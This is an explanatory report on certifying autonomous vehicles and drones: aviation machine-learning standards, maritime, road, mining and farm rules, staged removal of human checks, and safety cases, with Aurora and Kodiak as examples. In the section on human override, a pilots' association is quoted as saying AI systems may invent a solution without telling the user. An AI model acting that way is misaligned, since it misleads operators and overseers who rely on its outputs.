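Conventional aviation software standards don't work well for neural networks. Testers normally measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, because an untested branch may hide an error. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Testing the landing network on one photograph of a clearing would therefore give full coverage without showing how the network handles other clearings.

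The new standard therefore concentrates on data, training and measured performance. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides based on the seventh draft, its first edition has several limits:

- It covers only software that learns from labelled examples before it enters service and then stays fixed.
- Developers can use it only up to assurance level C, where A is the strictest.
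- It leaves out human factors, such as whether a supervisor can understand the system's alerts.
- It leaves out information security, which includes deliberate interference.

In certified aviation, a function whose failure could be catastrophic normally needs level A. The standard is capped at level C, so a developer can't use it for a network that performs such a function alone. But under ARP4754B's allowance for two independent functions, a learned landing program at level C could work beside a conventional monitor at level A.

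The developer would have to justify that lower level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. EASA will also initially reject components that contain anything at level A or B. So for steps that could kill someone, the emerging aviation approach allows learned software mainly where a conventional system can catch its mistakes. The cargo drone, at SAIL II, does not go through this kind of certification, but its designer could reasonably follow the same rule.

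The two omissions matter more in remote places than at airports. A supervisor who sees the clearing only through the drone's software depends on how well it shows its uncertainty, and nobody is near a drone over empty forest to notice that its satellite signal is false. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists separate reports on human factors and information security, both due by the end of 2026. A report on reinforcement learning should follow by mid-2027.

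The standard is late. The slides gave a target of June 2026, after a first ballot that produced about 1,800 comments. In late October, EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December.

The FAA has started from individual applications instead. It agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to approve a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D, near the bottom of the scale. This approach is a good way to learn what evidence a network needs, but it provides almost no evidence about networks that act without a person. In June 2026, the American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently.

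### When somebody verifies the output

EASA has proposed that a software tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This would avoid part of this problem, because an error could then do harm only if the verification also missed it, so the quality of the tool's development would matter less.

Suppose software plans 1,000 routes a year for the cargo drone and staff spend five minutes checking each one, or about 83 hours a year. If they check every route for terrain, obstacles, people and energy, using their own sources, the operator needs little evidence about the planning software. If they check only one route in ten, the operator relies on the software for the other nine. If they check every route for villages but not for masts, the operator relies on the software to avoid masts. And if staff use the same map as the software, their check won't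 catch a mast missing from that map.

The same reasoning works for a step in flight, although EASA proposed it for tools:

| Step | What the second system verifies | What the first system still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 11. Release the cargo | That the drone is on the ground with its rotors stopped | That it releases the load completely |
| 9. Descend and touch down | Slope, visible obstacles and rate of descent | That it avoids ditches under tall grass |
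| 5. Choose a cruise speed | Nothing | Everything, though the harm is slight |

At step 11, a switch that cuts power to the latch prevents a drop in flight, whatever the release software commands. The designer then has to prove that the switch works, which is much easier than proving that the software does. The landing monitor verifies only part of the landing program's choice, so the designer still needs evidence for the rest. ASTM's run-time assurance standard likewise moves the burden of proof from a complex function to its monitor.

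When nobody verifies a step's output, all the evidence has to come from the system that performs the step. EASA also wants the effort to match the risk, which makes step 5 easy to approve. A landing beside people is much harder to approve, since the operator would need 150,000 failure-free landings to justify it by testing alone. Before dropping a check, an operator should therefore identify the evidence that the check had made unnecessary and collect it.

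### Ships and the master ashore

The IMO's MASS Code has applied to cargo ships on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026. It covers both remotely controlled and autonomous ships, which must also meet the ordinary safety conventions. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032. The IMO's safety committee is due to restart the working group in December 2026 that will plan how to collect experience with the voluntary code.

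The International Maritime Organization (IMO) calls a ship autonomous if its technology can control actions without human intervention and someone has verified this, so the IMO's code allows a ship to carry out an operation by itself. But the IMO also stresses human oversight, and the ship must still have a master, who may work from an office ashore but keeps overall responsibility at all times.

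In 2023, an IMO working group agreed that the master of an autonomous ship should have the means to intervene when necessary, whatever the ship's degree of autonomy. The agreement's effect depends largely on what "when necessary" means if the link to the ship fails. A master ashore can then remain legally responsible but can't change the ship's course. The agreement makes sense only if the master also approves, before departure, what the ship will do without a link.

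Human override is still more realistic at sea than in the last metres of a drone's descent. Two ships approaching head-on at 10 m/s each take more than eight minutes to close a 10 km gap. That gives a person ashore with a working link time to look at the radar, call the other ship and change course.

The code assumes some infrastructure, chiefly a data connection and a remote operations centre, but not that the sea has been prepared for the ship. Instead, it relies heavily on risk assessment and robust design for evidence, so each owner has to show how a particular ship will cope.

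### Roads, mines and farms

In June 2026, a UN forum approved global rules that allow a vehicle to drive itself with nobody able to intervene in time. One version is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is for countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN vehicle regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption, so approvals under the new rules are unlikely before 2027.

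The drafts that led to these rules required a manufacturer to run a safety management system, present a safety case, pass tests and keep monitoring its vehicles in service. They used a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. National laws separately decide who pays for a crash and whether an approved vehicle may use a country's roads. The rules are for road traffic, so they are only indirectly useful for a truck on a private oilfield track.

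Mines use ISO 17757, an international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. It allows a machine to work with nobody on board or steering it from afar, as part of a system that includes a radio network, positioning, a terrain map and a way to stop machines remotely. The mine must also control who enters the area. Much of the evidence therefore concerns the site as well as the truck. The 2014 collision between a driverless truck and a water cart happened in this kind of controlled area.

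If ISO 17757 were applied to the clearing, it would require almost everything the clearing lacks. Its access rule is the most useful part for the drone's operator, because a rope around the landing area can keep people out of the drone's path without a data link.

Farm machines work on land that is less closed off than a mine but more so than open country. ISO 18497 became a four-part standard in 2024 and covers design principles, protection against obstacles, operating zones and methods of verification. A tractor can work alone inside a defined zone if it can deal with the obstacles there. Fields rarely have gates and guards as mines do, so the machine has to detect more for itself.

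By contrast, California's workplace safety rules, which predate driverless tractors by decades, require self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator at the controls while it moves under its own power. In 2022 the state's standards board rejected a petition from the tractor maker Monarch to change this. A driverless tractor could therefore be illegal to use on a Californian farm without a person on board, even if it meets ISO 18497. An operator on board can stop the tractor when a sensor misses a child, but is also exposed to dust, pesticides and a possible rollover.

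### Should the law require a human override?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain "the sole decision-making authority". It told Halldale that AI systems may stop giving answers at the edge of their operating domain, or make up a solution without telling the user. The concern is sound, though pilots also have an interest in keeping their jobs. A person looking at the picture might notice a pond that the drone's software has mistaken for level ground.

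A legal duty also protects human checks from cost-cutting. If one supervisor can handle eight drones properly, a company under pressure may assign 20, and the failures will be rare enough that nobody notices for months. A law that requires a working override gives inspectors a rule to enforce.

The best case for a human override is at the fleet level. When two Amazon drones crashed four minutes apart, nobody could have saved either one in its last seconds, but a person with the authority and a working control could have stopped the next launch. A person has minutes to make that decision and doesn't need a link to a falling drone. The decision also depends on suspecting a shared fault, which software may be poor at.

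Opponents of a general requirement argue that it often creates a duty nobody can perform. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect, and that such policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. He studied decisions such as who gets bail or benefits, where an official usually has far more time than a drone's supervisor. If oversight fails there, a law can't make it work in the last three seconds of a landing, and the named supervisor may still take the blame.

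A law that required an override to be possible at every moment could also ban remote flights by accident. Suppose the drone's link drops at random three times an hour, for an average of 30 seconds. The chance of an hour-long leg without any gap is e^(−3), or 5%, so the law would make 95% of legs illegal, even though most of the gaps would cause no danger over empty forest. If the law allowed gaps of up to two minutes, only about 5% of legs would break it, assuming gap lengths are exponentially distributed.

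An override lets anyone who obtains the supervisor's access command the drone, and an honest supervisor can press the wrong button. Engineers can reduce the first risk with authentication and the second with a monitor that rejects dangerous commands. But if the monitor can reject the supervisor's commands, the machine has final control, which the requirement was meant to prevent.

Different steps need different safeguards. A law could require a human override wherever the operator can show that a person has the information, the time and a working control, and an independent system wherever that is impossible. It could also require a named person who approves the mission and can ground the fleet. Germany's 2021 law on driverless road vehicles is close to this. It requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off and approve manoeuvres remotely, but who need not watch it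 constantly. If nobody responds, the vehicle has to reach a safe stop by itself.

Such a law would be harder to enforce than a rule that a human must be in control, because inspectors would have to examine each step. It would also be much harder to satisfy by just naming a person in a procedure.

### The rules compared

| Rule and status | May a step run with nobody able to intervene? | Who is responsible? | What evidence? | Does it assume infrastructure? |
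|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 108, US drones; final rule not out by 3 December 2026 | As a contingency after a lost link | The operator, with an operations supervisor in charge of safety | Tests against industry standards, then reports of hours and failures | Yes: communications, controlled sites, data services and aircraft that broadcast their position |
| NPA 2025-07, AI in European aviation; proposed | Outside its scope, which ends at Level 2 | People keep oversight of the system | Risk assessment, data quality, performance and monitoring | Depends on the stated operating domain |
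| EASA's Proposed Issue 03; draft guidance | Level 3 includes operations with no person present | Still a question for regulators to put to applicants | Similar to the above, plus measures for the risks of reduced oversight | Depends on the stated operating domain |
| ED-324/ARP6983, machine learning in aviation; draft | Does not decide, but stops at assurance level C | Outside its scope | Data, training and measured performance | No |
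| MASS Code, cargo ships; voluntary | Yes, with human oversight | The master, even ashore | Risk assessment and approval of the ship's design and operation | Yes: a data connection and a remote centre |
| UN driving rules; approved June 2026 | Yes, inside the operating domain | National law decides | Safety management, safety case, tests and monitoring in service | Yes: roads |
| ISO 17757, mining machines; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Yes, inside a controlled area | Usually the mine operator, under workplace law | Risk assessment of the machine and the site | Yes: radio network, map and access control |
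| ISO 18497, farm machines; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Yes, inside a defined zone | National law decides | Verification of the design and of obstacle protection | Partly: a defined zone |
| California's farm rule, as upheld in 2022 | No | The employer | An operator at the controls, whatever the evidence | No |

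## Removing a check in stages and deciding when to put it back

On the cargo drone's first flights, a supervisor should watch nearly everything, including steps that could eventually run unchecked. If the operator then removes the checks a few at a time, it can measure how often each check catches an error before removing it.

California's rules for heavy driverless trucks follow this pattern. According to Kodiak AI (2026), companies must test with a driver on board, then without one, before putting driverless trucks into service. Kodiak received a permit for the first phase in August.

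### Four stages

For the cargo drone, the stages might look like this. The numbers are examples.

| Stage | Entry condition | Measure | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the software's outputs without acting on them | Staff have graded the step and defined an error in writing | Dangerous choices per 100 recorded | 300 choices in a row without a dangerous one |
| 2. Act on the outputs with the check in place | Stage 1 is complete, and the supervisor has the information, time and control to intervene | Needed catches and missed errors, per hour or per landing | The 95% upper bound on the two together is below the limit for the place |
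| 3. Remove the check for the lowest-graded steps | Stage 2 is complete, the remaining risk is acceptable, and staff can restore the check | Failures, near misses and errors in recordings | 1,000 flight hours without a breached indicator |
| 4. Widen to other steps or places, one change at a time | Engineers have updated the safety case for the change | The same, logged separately for the new condition | The bound for the new condition alone is below its limit |

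Stage 1 works well for single decisions but badly for steering. While a pilot picks the landing spots, the landing program can record the spots it would have picked, and staff can inspect them later. A steering program that drifts 10 cm to the left every second would be 6 m off after a minute, but because the pilot keeps the drone on course, the log contains only 60 small errors.

At stage 3, the supervisor first stops watching the operations whose worst outcomes are slight, which are take-off and landing at the empty base and the choice of cruise speed. A human still checks the landing spot and the rotor restart.

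Removing a check also removes a way of counting errors. If software errs once in 500 flights and staff review a random one flight in 20, they will find one error per 10,000 flights on average. Staff should therefore also review every flight in which a monitor intervened or came close to intervening.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has expanded its service in steps. Jacobs's *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* describes four software releases after April 2025. The first covered daytime driving between Dallas and Houston, later ones added night driving and a route to El Paso, and the most recent handles more varied terrain and climates. Changing the software and the driving conditions together is hard to avoid, but it makes the cause of any new fault harder to find.

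### What a check is worth

Suppose supervisors intervene 12 times in 6,000 hours of cargo-drone flights. Some interventions prevented a loss of control, and others interrupted a drone that was doing fine.

To find out which interventions were needed, engineers replay each one in simulation. They start just before the intervention, leave out the supervisor's command and let the software continue, with small variations in wind and sensor error. Any on-board monitor that the drone will keep also runs in the replay. If the drone then loses control or hurts someone, the intervention was needed.

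Computing power is hardly a constraint. Kodiak AI (2026) says its simulation tool can run more than a million simulations an hour for about a tenth of a cent each, so replaying each of the 12 interventions 1,000 times would cost about $12.

Making the replay realistic is much harder. If the supervisor stopped a landing on a pond that the software had mistaken for level ground, a replay that uses the software's own height map will show a perfect landing, so engineers need a separate survey of the site. They also have to model how people react, because a child who stopped running when the drone climbed away might not have stopped if it had kept descending.

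If three of the 12 interventions were needed and no error got past the supervisors, the rate is one needed intervention per 2,000 hours. Three events are a small sample, so the true rate could be higher, with a 95% upper bound of about one per 770 hours.

| | Forest, 5 people per km² | Suburb, 2,500 people per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of losing control | One in 500 hours | One in 250,000 hours |
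| Does a bound of one in 770 hours meet it? | Yes | No, it is over 300 times too high |
| Lives the check saves, at one catch per 2,000 hours | One in 4 million hours | One in 8,000 hours |

The last row uses the earlier estimates of one death per 2,000 crashes over the forest and one per four crashes over the suburb. A supervisor who prevents the same number of crashes in both places therefore saves 500 times as many lives over the suburb.

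Engineers may disagree about which of the 12 interventions were needed, but they don't have to settle every case, because the forest result holds as long as no more than six were. With seven, the bound rises to one in about 460 hours, which exceeds the limit.

They do have to sort the catches by step. The 6,000 hours include 3,000 landings at the clearing. If all three needed catches happened there, one landing in 1,000 would go wrong without the supervisor, which is 50 times the tolerable rate. The supervisor could then stop watching the cruise but would still have to approve the landing spot.

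If each of the nine needless interventions led to a sudden climb, and one such climb in 20 ended in an accident, as in the earlier example, they caused 0.45 accidents on average. The check then prevented a net 3 − 0.45 = 2.55 accidents, or one in about 2,350 hours.

Over the forest, the check mostly saves drones. Saving one $60,000 drone every 2,000 flight hours is worth $30 per flight hour. A supervisor who costs $60 an hour and looks after eight drones costs $7.50 per flight hour, so the operator may want to keep the check after safety no longer requires it.

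### The safety case and its indicators

A catch rate is one piece of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The best-known standard for safety cases for self-driving products is UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL (2023).

The standard helps developers build and evaluate the argument, but Underwriters Laboratories says it sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk and does not cover road testing. A company could therefore follow it carefully and still choose a target that is too weak. Philip Koopman, who led its development, says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that developers have to address only the items that matter for their product. The list is long so that they don't overlook any of those items. Since the developer decides which items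 matter, a reviewer should read the reasons for each omission.

For landing at the clearing, the top claim might be that no more than one landing in 50,000 goes wrong. Two claims support it:

- The landing program errs no more than once in 500 landings.
- The separate monitor stops at least 99% of those errors.

Each claim needs evidence before the service begins and a way to detect afterwards if it is false. UL 4600 calls the measures for detecting this safety performance indicators. According to slides from Edge Case Research (2020), Koopman's company, they should show whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether data from the field look as expected. Koopman's later work ties each indicator to a specific claim and sets a threshold for the indicator. A breach of that threshold casts doubt on the claim even if nobody has been hurt.

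Suppose the monitor stops five of the first 1,000 landings, where the claim allows two on average. If that rate continues and the monitor stops 99% of errors, one landing in 20,000 will go wrong, which is 2.5 times the tolerable rate. The operator would probably wait years for an accident to reveal this.

A breach should then reopen the argument in a fixed order:

1. The operator restores a check on the landing or stops deliveries to clearings.
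2. Engineers list every claim that relied on the doubtful one, including the top claim.
3. They find the cause. Perhaps all five errors happened in tall summer grass.
4. They correct the software, or narrow the operating domain to exclude tall grass.
5. They collect new evidence for the changed claim, and someone outside the team reviews it before the check goes away again.

The threshold of five stops in 1,000 landings is a compromise between missing bad programs and investigating adequate ones. A program that just meets the claim has a 5% chance of reaching it and being investigated needlessly, compared with a 71% chance for one that errs three times as often as claimed. A threshold of three would catch more bad programs but would raise a false alarm for about one adequate program in three.

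The number of stops doesn't reveal the errors the monitor missed. The operator needs another indicator for those, such as the drone's tilt after each touchdown.

Kodiak also publishes the share of its safety case that is "materially complete". For long-haul driving, it reported 78% for November 2025 (Kodiak AI, *Best of 2025*) and 93% for the end of August 2026 (Kodiak AI, 2026). This share measures progress with the work and is a weak guide to the remaining risk, since the missing 7% could include the evidence that the truck stops for pedestrians. The share should fall whenever a breached indicator reopens a claim.

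### What makes earlier evidence void

A change can undermine a claim in the safety case before it affects any indicator, so operators should review the case when something changes, without waiting for a breach.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that usually survives | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| New landing software | Landings with the old version | Tests of the motors, latch and link | Stage 1, starting with recordings of earlier flights |
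| First winter | Terrain matching over snow, battery range | Tests of the latch switch, once repeated in the cold | Stage 2 for navigation and energy |
| A new, steeper valley | Link coverage, choice of landing spots | Failure rates of motors and batteries | Stage 2 for the landing, after a survey of the link |
| More people or aircraft | Estimates of whom the drone could hit | Most evidence about how often the drone fails | A new calculation of the tolerable rate |

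After an update to the landing software, testers also have to try the landing monitor on the new program's typical mistakes.

An increase in the number of people below can invalidate a safety case even if the drone hasn't changed. If hunters raise the population of the forest from 5 to 50 people per square kilometre every autumn, the tolerable rate falls from one loss of control in 500 hours to one in 5,000. The bound of one in 770 hours is then too high, and the operator has to restore the check, change the route or stop flying until the season ends.

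### Moving the sand trucks to public roads

A larger change is due in early 2027, when the Permian Basin sand trucks will start using public roads if regulators agree. Their driverless hours so far come from private roads, where traffic averages under 20 mph (32 km/h), according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

The difference in speed alone makes much of the collision evidence from the private road inapplicable to the highway. With braking at 2.5 m/s², a truck needs about 16 m to stop from 20 mph and about 170 m from 65 mph (105 km/h), not counting reaction time. A sensor that detects a stopped car at 100 m therefore gives the truck ample room to stop on the private road but too little on the highway.

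| Evidence from private roads | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Backup steering, braking and power take over after a fault | Mostly, after tests at higher speed |
| Sensors survive dust, heat and vibration | Yes, if the hardware stays the same |
| The software detects cattle and passes oncoming trucks | Partly, since everything approaches faster |
| The truck stops and asks for help when it can't proceed | Partly, because stopping on a highway can cause a crash |
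| Low-speed collision record | Hardly at all |
| Behaviour at traffic lights, school buses and busy junctions | Little or no evidence exists to carry over |

Even the hardware evidence may not carry over completely. In the second quarter of 2026, Kodiak introduced a new generation of its system with nearly 50% more computing power. It expects the new sensor housings to last nearly 50% longer, based on stress tests rather than years of use in the oilfield. The load may also change. FreightWaves reports that one truck has pulled three trailers with a combined loaded weight above 135 tons, while the usual federal limit on American interstates is 40 tons. A lighter truck behaves differently, so its braking and stability need their own tests.

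People outside the company also have to learn about the trucks. Kodiak AI instructs emergency crews to make sure the truck has stopped, check that its amber beacons are flashing and approach from the passenger side. Staff at a well site can learn this once, but on a public road the first person to reach a crash may never have heard of Kodiak.

Kodiak uses one software architecture everywhere but writes a separate safety case for each operating environment, rather than treating its private-road record as sufficient. Its highway case builds on the one for the oilfield. Public roads in the Permian Basin fall somewhere between oilfield roads and highways, because they can combine highway speeds with oncoming traffic and junctions.

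Aurora has a contract to haul sand with 30 trucks on public roads in the same basin, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Kodiak could learn from Aurora's records which hazards to expect there, but not how its own software would respond. It would be sensible to start the sand trucks at stage 2, with a driver on board and a separate count of needed catches for public roads.

### Why Aurora put an observer back

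Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in April 2025. Less than three weeks later, it moved an observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, into the driver's seat. Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, says the truck maker PACCAR asked for this because of "certain prototype parts" in its vehicle.

Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, wrote that the observer wasn't necessary for safety and would not operate the truck. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. Both can be true, since someone in the driver's seat can presumably reach the brake, but an observer with no duty to supervise is a poor check. A reviewer should ask whether any observer ever touched the controls, because Aurora counts these trips as driverless.

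PACCAR's caution was reasonable. Urmson cited 2.7 million tests, but that number doesn't show how well the tests covered PACCAR's prototype parts, which PACCAR probably understood better than Aurora did.

ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* reported a plan to launch trucks without an observer from the second quarter of 2026. The trucks, International models with new Aurora hardware, arrived in July. Aurora had completed a safety case for this combination of truck and hardware beforehand. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports that nobody sits behind the wheel, though a roadside-assistance employee may ride in the back. According to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*, the bank Morgan Stanley said at the time that PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved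 running without an observer. Aurora therefore removed the observer by using another manufacturer's truck, apparently without resolving PACCAR's objection.

Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles (about 700,000 km) by the end of June 2026, before that launch. Even if none of them included a fatal crash, the rule of three rules out only a fatal crash rate above about one per 147,000 miles. Large trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash about once every 60 million miles. The case for removing the observer therefore depends almost entirely on other evidence. Aurora says the company Edge Case reviewed its safety case and found it well structured, but a well-structured safety case can still contain false claims.

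Kodiak planned to remove its own observer from the Dallas–Houston route by the end of 2026. In September it said that its trucks were completing the run without the observer taking control, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. How much this shows depends on the number of runs. Kodiak's service for the carrier Roehl covers the route four times a week, according to Kodiak AI (2026). If each run takes four hours, a year of that service without the observer needing to take control would only put an upper bound of about one per 280 hours on the rate of needed interventions.

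### Restoring a check

Operators should need much less evidence to restore a check than to remove one. An unexplained loss of control, an indicator past its limit, a change in conditions or a manufacturer's doubts about a part should each be enough to restore it. Restoring a check unnecessarily costs little. At $7.50 per flight hour, 1,000 hours of unneeded supervision cost $7,500, an eighth of the price of one drone.

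An operator that removes a check must keep the means to restore it. If one supervisor can handle eight drones, a fleet of 40 needs five supervisors. An operator that has kept only two can supervise 16 drones, so it should ground the other 24 when it restores the check. Those two supervisors also need regular simulator practice.

### A reviewer's checklist

| Question for the operator | Reason to refuse or ask for more |
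|---|---|
| Which step loses its check, and what is the worst credible outcome? | The application treats the whole mission as one step |
| What can still stop an error in time? | A supervisor with only seconds to act, or a second system that uses the same sensor |
| What failure rate can this place tolerate? | The operator copied the target from a less populated place |
| Who defined a failure and a needed catch, and when? | Someone changed the definitions after seeing the results |
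| How many needed catches and missed errors occurred at this step? | The operator gives only total hours or miles |
| Does the 95% upper bound meet the limit? | Only the average rate does |
| What did the replays use as the true scene? | The software's own map or camera interpretation |
| What harm did the check itself cause? | Nobody counted needless interventions |
| What has changed since the tests? | New software, season, terrain, traffic or hardware without a review |
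| Which measurement would show that each claim is false? | The indicators count only accidents |
| What happens after a breach? | The service continues unchanged while engineers investigate |
| Who can restore the check or ground the fleet today? | No trained person is on duty, or that person needs a sales manager's consent |
| Have the makers of the vehicle and its critical parts agreed? | One of them still wants a person on board |
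| Who reviewed the safety case? | Only people whose bonus depends on the launch |
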